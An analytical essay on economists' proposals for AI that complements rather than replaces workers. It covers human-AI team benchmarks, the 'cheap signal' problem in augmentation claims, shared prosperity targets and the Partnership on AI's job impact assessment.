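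| Type | Example | Labor's share of income | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Roughly unchanged | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Roughly unchanged | Unclear |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling | A blood-oxygen meter that lets a technician do what once took a laboratory | Unclear | Unclear |
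| New-task-creating | Fiber optics, which electricians had to learn to install | Rises | Yes |

Very few tools pass this test. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that helps aircraft mechanics with difficult repairs. It only partly passes, because it lets beginners compete with experienced mechanics. Their example of a tool that clearly passes is one that trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a job almost nobody does yet.

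They give several reasons why companies build too little of this. One is taxes. Another is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on what they know, and managers may automate those jobs to keep the extra pay for shareholders, even if total output falls. A third is habit. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) had argued that automation attracts more investment the further it gets ahead of other approaches.

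Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues blame an ideology that makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) the field's highest goal. If investors expect machines to replace all expertise soon, they have no reason to pay for tools that support it. Acemoglu and colleagues thought in February 2026 that AGI was still distant, but in September OpenAI took the view that it had probably arrived. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument about reliability is better. A doctor can make good use of an imperfect instrument, but a machine that works alone must be almost flawless. That favors collaboration for now, though less so as systems make fewer mistakes.

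### Where the three differ

The three diagnoses are not independent. Klinova drafted her chapter in 2021, and Acemoglu commented on it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022) posted Brynjolfsson's essay the following January. Klinova had commented on that essay and on *How AI Fails Us*.

All three blame taxes and the ambitions of researchers. Klinova gives the most attention to how prizes, datasets and favorite stories shape a field's ambitions. Acemoglu gives more weight to profit, and in 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that, as economists, they had little to say about changing a field's ideology. Brynjolfsson divides the blame among his three groups.

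Brynjolfsson worries that citizens will lose all their bargaining power, and Acemoglu that wages will stagnate while productivity barely improves. Klinova worries most about people in countries that cannot tax the companies replacing them. The nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose are nearly all for American governments, and none would do much for a cashier in South Africa. They include using public spending on health care and education to encourage better tools, stronger antitrust enforcement, and protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI.

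The sharpest disagreement is over augmentation. Brynjolfsson writes that when technology augments people, more of the gains go to workers. Klinova had already warned that workers might get none of the gains. The 2026 paper is closer to her position, since it calls the effect of labor-augmenting technology unclear.

### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reject the distinction that all three rely on. They argue that a machine built to replace one worker can create opportunities for many others. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps made that skill nearly worthless and taxi drivers' pay fell, but millions of people who knew no routes could now drive for a living. AI that diagnoses illness could threaten doctors but let nurses do more. Automatic translation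 raised exports on eBay by 17.5 percent, which helped sellers who spoke only one language. Conversely, computers and the internet did things people could not do, which is the kind of technology Brynjolfsson recommends, yet they mostly benefited the well educated.

Agrawal and colleagues support this with a simple model. A job has two tasks, one that needs a rare skill and one that anybody can do. A skilled worker with two hours spends one on each, produces one unit and can earn at most that. If AI takes over the skilled task, anybody can do the job by spending both hours on the other one. Splitting the job wastes a fraction *β* of the output, and the AI costs *c* per unit. Each worker can then earn at most

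2 × (1 − *β*) × (1 − *c*)

As an invented example, if *β* is 15 percent and *c* is 20 percent, the result is 1.36, and even the skilled worker can gain. If *β* is 30 percent and *c* is 50 percent, the result is 0.7. Someone without the skill who could earn 0.6 elsewhere is then better off, but the skilled worker, who may have earned close to 1, is worse off. So cheap, effective AI is better for workers in this model too.

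The model gives an upper limit on what workers could earn. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI would have enough market power to keep the gains, as Brynjolfsson fears. The new opportunities may also be short-lived. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that ride-hailing opened taxi driving to many people, but average earnings for American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 percent of the national average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. Driverless taxis are now taking over the driving, which maps had left to people.

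In 2026 Gans criticized the idea of pro-worker AI in his newsletter. He argued that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads it cannot easily make it more valuable. For example, teaching everyone to read reduced the advantage of people who already could, but schools are not considered bad for workers. He also thought the effects of technologies are too hard to predict for governments to favor some kinds over others, unless economists first show what the market fails to price.

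Gans's comparison with schools shows how narrow the definition is. However, Acemoglu and colleagues say only that technologies outside it have losers as well as winners, not that they are bad. Gans also sees no obvious link between any of their policies and a bias in the market. That goes too far, because unequal taxes on labor and capital are such a bias.

Klinova and Korinek had answered the point about prediction three years earlier, in *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks* (2023), where they wrote that uncertainty about who will gain is no excuse for "never posing the question in the first place". They added that the incentives to cut labor costs are "artificially inflated". This second claim is a good reply to anyone who would leave the matter to the market, because a government can correct a skewed tax without predicting what any invention will do. But it does not show that governments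 or laboratories can tell in advance which inventions will help workers.

This argument is a weaker reply to Agrawal and colleagues, whose main claim is that replacing a scarce skill can raise the pay of everyone who lacked it. Klinova and Korinek's seven questions can allow for that, because they cover which workers gain and which lose. A diagnostic system that let three million American nurses do more might well increase the demand for labor, even if its developers had tested it against doctors and aimed to beat them. A human score on a leaderboard would then be a poor guide to a product's effect on jobs, which would depend more on whose skill the machine had copied and how long people kept doing the rest of the job.

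## Her alternatives for research and product design, and how they have been tested

Klinova wants researchers to measure how well a person and a machine perform together, instead of whether the machine can beat the person. She credits the idea to two contributors to a 2021 article on AI's grand challenges in *AI Magazine*. Frank Chen, who complained that the AI community "has historically fetishized beating or replacing humans", proposed judging progress by whether people and AI together do better than either alone. Steve Cross suggested a "Reddy test" for whole teams, which pilots and air traffic staff working with AI might pass by handling an unprecedented emergency.

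Klinova adds that new datasets should test whether a system makes a worker more productive "in non-exploitative ways", and that governments should run prize contests to give such goals prestige. Young researchers in particular look to contests for problems worth working on. Her model for these contests is DARPA's driving challenge, after which the agency ran others in robotics and automated network defense.

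The driverless-vehicle contest is an awkward model for her purpose, because it promoted a technology that she cites elsewhere as an example of displacing workers. It was also easy to judge, since a vehicle either finished the course or did not. Even if a prize attracts researchers, rules that reward good jobs would be much harder to write, because judges would have to look at pay, pace of work and working conditions, perhaps months after people began using a system.

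### Keeping score

Suppose a person working alone scores *H* on a task, an AI system alone scores *A*, and the two together score *T*. On a human-parity benchmark, the system succeeds when *A* reaches *H*, and nobody measures *T*. Chen's rule is different:

*T* > the larger of *H* and *A*

If the person scores 70, the system 60 and the pair 80, the system falls short of parity but the pair passes Chen's test. If a better system scores 90 and the pair 85, the system exceeds parity but the pair fails the test, because the system would have done better alone. A company selling this system could still truthfully advertise a 15-point improvement in the person's score by comparing *T* only with *H*.

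Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. (In chess, a centaur is a human player teamed with a computer.) Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a guide to the project, sets out the scoring in a form borrowed from economics:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the quality of the result, *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. Testers measure the result with computing alone, with human time alone, and with both together. They can also calculate how much one more minute of human time improves the result, which is the measure most closely related to Klinova's concern with the demand for labor.

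### Benchmarks built since 2025

For *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose tasks by asking more than 1,500 workers to rate how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation. They built 130 tasks in 35 occupations from duties that scored above 3 out of 5. Reporters, for example, most wanted to hand over checking source material. GDPval has an AI model edit an article from a prepared packet of sources, while JobBench has it compare water-quality records from several years and identify the communities at risk. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9 percent on the harder half of the tasks.

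Li and colleagues present this as enhancing workers instead of replacing them. But the agents work alone, so there is no score for humans and AI working as a team, and the designers also ranked occupations by total wages, much as OpenAI did for GDPval. Asking workers what they want to delegate is a real improvement, but it doesn't determine what their employer will do. A newspaper whose reporters delegate fact-checking to AI could publish more stories or employ fewer reporters.

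Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, tested how AI agents perform with feedback from human experts. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had paid for. An expert freelancer marked each agent's work against a checklist, and an agent that failed could try again with the expert's comments. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8 percent of the jobs alone and 51.2 percent after retrying with comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 19.9 to 32.3 percent, and GPT-5 from 19.6 to 33.5 percent. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the agents retry without comments, so part of the gain may come from having a second chance.

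A third design uses no human participants. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) had AI models write advice for a weaker model, which then did the work. The model that was best at doing the work itself gave the best advice on only two of seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the models. The experiment is only indirect evidence about workers, since a person might ignore bad advice that a weak model follows, but it gives some reason to doubt that the model that works best alone is also the best assistant.

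In 2023 Klinova complained about a lack of benchmarks for AI that complements workers. Researchers have since built several, but these don't have the standing she hoped for. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) found that benchmarks still ranked agents in isolation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared".

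One reason is that a laboratory can run a solo benchmark overnight, while a team test requires recruiting people, training them and allowing for differences in their skill. Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests for basic screening, use simulated people while developers are refining a system, and save real participants for systems close to release. They admit that simulated people probably lack the biases and fatigue of real ones.

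They also outline a first test, in which programmers would fix real faults in open-source software. Some would work alone and others with AI, either side by side or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also work alone. Before and after, the programmers would solve other problems without AI, to show whether they had learned anything. Measuring learning comes closer to what Klinova wants than most other proposed measures do, because a worker who has learned something is also worth more to the next employer.

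### Whether people and AI do better together

Older experiments were discouraging. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved decisions, and results were better when people were creating something. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

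Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. A newer one gives a much better result for teams. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, gave programming problems to 45 experienced developers and five AI models. The models alone solved 0.67 percent of the problems, the developers alone 18.89 percent, and developers working with AI 31.11 percent. This easily passes Chen's test, but Luo and colleagues chose problems that made that likely. They accepted a type of problem only if a standard model solved no more than 5 percent of the examples and no leading model solved more than 10 percent. They also added tedious work to slow down anyone without AI. Their experiment shows that some problems require both people and AI, but not how common such problems are at work.

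Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, used more ordinary work. They recruited 93 American freelancers through Upwork and gave them tasks that matched their occupations, many of them from GDPval. Each person worked with a randomly assigned AI agent, and other AI systems graded the 386 results. To separate the agent's contribution from the person's, Shao and colleagues borrowed a method for rating players in team video games:

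score = agent's skill + person's skill + chance

If somebody does well with every agent, the method credits the person. If an agent does well with everybody, it credits the agent.

Three of the agents, Gemini CLI, Codex and Claude Code, had similar text-only interfaces. They ranked in that order when working alone and in the reverse order when working with people. Their solo scores were little more than two points apart, so this is modest evidence that choosing an assistant by its solo score leads to the wrong choice. Claude Cowork ranked highest with people. It used the same model as Claude Code but had a graphical interface for people who don't program, a difference that a solo test of the model could not have shown.

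The results also depended heavily on participants' skill. The most skilled quarter beat the agent working alone 74 percent of the time, and the least skilled quarter only 27 percent. But Shao and colleagues estimated skill from the same sessions, so their method produces some of this gap. They also didn't have anyone do the tasks without AI, so Chen's test cannot be applied in full. After the sessions, participants thought AI could work more independently than they had previously believed, but they did not want it to.

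Another experiment complicates Klinova's view that AI will not complement workers until the field changes its goals. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, the experimenters gave professionals AI models trained with different amounts of computing power and measured how long their work took. More computing power accounted for about 56 percent of the reduction in time, and better algorithms and users' learning accounted for the rest. General progress in AI thus made professionals faster without any benchmark that measured how well models helped them. But saving time does not necessarily raise demand for their work, and a model built to assist them might have saved more time.

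### When the machine does better alone

When an AI system scores higher alone than with a person, the team score partly measures how little the person lowers the system's score. In the earlier example, the system scored 90 alone and 85 with a person. Its developers could raise the team score to 90 by persuading the person to accept every answer, which would make the person unnecessary.

Some team tests would still be useful. An airline or hospital may need a person to take responsibility for a decision even if the machine is usually right, and testers can measure how often that person catches the machine's mistakes. But this tests supervision, and gives an employer no reason to hire more people than supervision requires.

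Coey (2026) argues that partnerships between people and AI will not last, because automating one part of a job makes the rest more expensive by comparison. Suppose someone spends half the day programming and half communicating with colleagues. Halving the time spent on communication would raise output by a third. If AI already did all the programming, the same saving would double output. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to automate whatever people still do. The arithmetic is right, but companies may not be able to automate all the remaining work, and customers may prefer a person for some of it.

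Even while people still improve the result, a higher team score need not increase the demand for their work. Upwork's figures help to show why. Expert feedback is worth buying if the job is valuable enough to justify its cost:

minimum job value = cost of feedback ÷ increase in the chance of success

Expert feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate by about 11.5 percentage points. If that feedback cost $10, a client should buy it for any job worth more than about $87. If a better agent succeeded 80 percent of the time alone and 85 percent with feedback, the team's success rate would rise from about 51 to 85 percent. But the expert would add only 5 points and, at the same price, be worth hiring only for jobs worth more than $200. Experts would lose work unless the better agent brought in enough new, valuable jobs.

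Upwork has a practical use for such figures. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, a company that plans to sell work in small pieces must know which pieces a machine can finish by itself. The tests that identify where an expert helps can also show clients where they don't need one. Team benchmarks are better than parity benchmarks at finding good assistants, but to serve Klinova's purpose, testers would also have to report what the person adds.

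### Augmentation as a cheap signal

A similar problem arises when companies describe their products. Klinova calls the claim "our AI augments humans" a cheap signal, a term from game theory for a message so easy to send that honest and dishonest senders can both use it. Buyers therefore can't tell from the claim whether the company is honest.

Her main example is workplace surveillance, which vendors sell as "worker productivity monitoring" although employers can use it against slower workers. Scheduling software can let an employer call workers in or cancel their shifts at the last minute, so the workers bear the cost of a slow day. Workers may even be training a system to replace them, usually without royalties or any share in the company.

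Klinova wants companies to back up the claim with evidence that is hard to fake. They would report their effects on demand for labor, publish independent surveys of the workers who use the product, and explain how those workers could challenge decisions. Governments could then buy AI only from companies that disclose this information. The disclosures would help buyers more than a slogan does, but a company could still choose to survey the workplace with the most contented workers unless someone else picked the workplace.

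### Shared prosperity targets

The Partnership on AI proposed shared prosperity targets in 2021 to give companies something definite to report. These are measurable commitments by AI companies to expand the number of good jobs in the wider economy. At the GovAI seminar, Klinova compared them with targets for carbon emissions. Nobody can predict exactly how one factory will change the climate, but its emissions are a usable proxy. She hoped to find similar proxies for a product's effect on workers, covering the availability and pay of jobs, their quality, and who gets them. Stephanie Bell planned field research with workers in several countries to find out which aspects of job quality mattered most to them.

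The comparison has limits. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but a job in Manila is not interchangeable with a job in California. A company can also count what its own factories emit, while most of the jobs an AI company affects are at other firms. Robert Seamans raised this difficulty at the seminar, saying that it is much easier to call a target measurable than to measure it. Klinova agreed and said that the next task was to work out how to do so.

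Seamans also asked whether companies would adopt such a scheme voluntarily. He was fairly hopeful, because about 60 percent of the AI start-ups he and his colleagues surveyed had adopted ethical principles, more than he had expected. Start-ups that worked closely with large technology companies were more likely to have such principles, so he suggested recruiting the large companies first. He thought customers might pay extra for products that are good for workers, as some do for eggs from well-treated hens. Bell replied that the evidence on this was mixed.

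By Klinova's own standard, the survey is weak evidence. Publishing principles requires almost nothing of a company, whereas a jobs target might require it to give up a profitable product. She also allowed for regulators to encourage adoption. In *Steering AI for shared prosperity*, Klinova and Bell later argued that voluntary schemes can test an idea and make it easier for governments to adopt. That is a reasonable case for starting with volunteers, but it depends on some companies trying the idea.

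### Assessing a call-center assistant

In 2023 the Partnership on AI published its Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity, which include a Job Impact Assessment. The assessment lists signs that a product may help workers, called signals of opportunity, and signs that it may harm them, called signals of risk. A company using it does not have to calculate the product's total effect on jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to call-center agents while they chatted with customers. Agents with the assistant solved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. According to Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), customers were also more polite and less likely to ask for a manager, and fewer new agents quit. An assessor could record higher productivity,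 better working conditions and easier entry for beginners as opportunities.

The same features also create risks. The developers trained the assistant on conversations by the company's best agents, so an assessor would ask whether those agents had consented and been paid. If managers raise quotas because work gets faster, agents may be under more strain. The software could also record everything they type. If it becomes good enough to answer customers directly, it could take over the main task of the job.

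The opportunities do not cancel the risks because different people may experience them. A beginner's easier first month does not make up for the harm to an expert whose knowledge the company has copied, or to an applicant it no longer needs to hire. A single score would hide those losses and leave the company with less reason to prevent them. Listing them separately lets the company act on each one, for example by paying the expert or limiting what managers can monitor. However, the assessment does not clearly establish whether a product with both serious opportunities and serious risks is acceptable, so a company can complete it honestly and launch the product anyway.

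There is little evidence that companies have changed their products in response. In their account of three years' work at the Partnership, Klinova and Bell report that a leading AI company had cited the 2021 agenda in its research on the labor market. The company was OpenAI, and the research was a 2022 plan for studying the economic effects of AI that writes code. Klinova and Bell do not name any company that had set itself a shared prosperity target.
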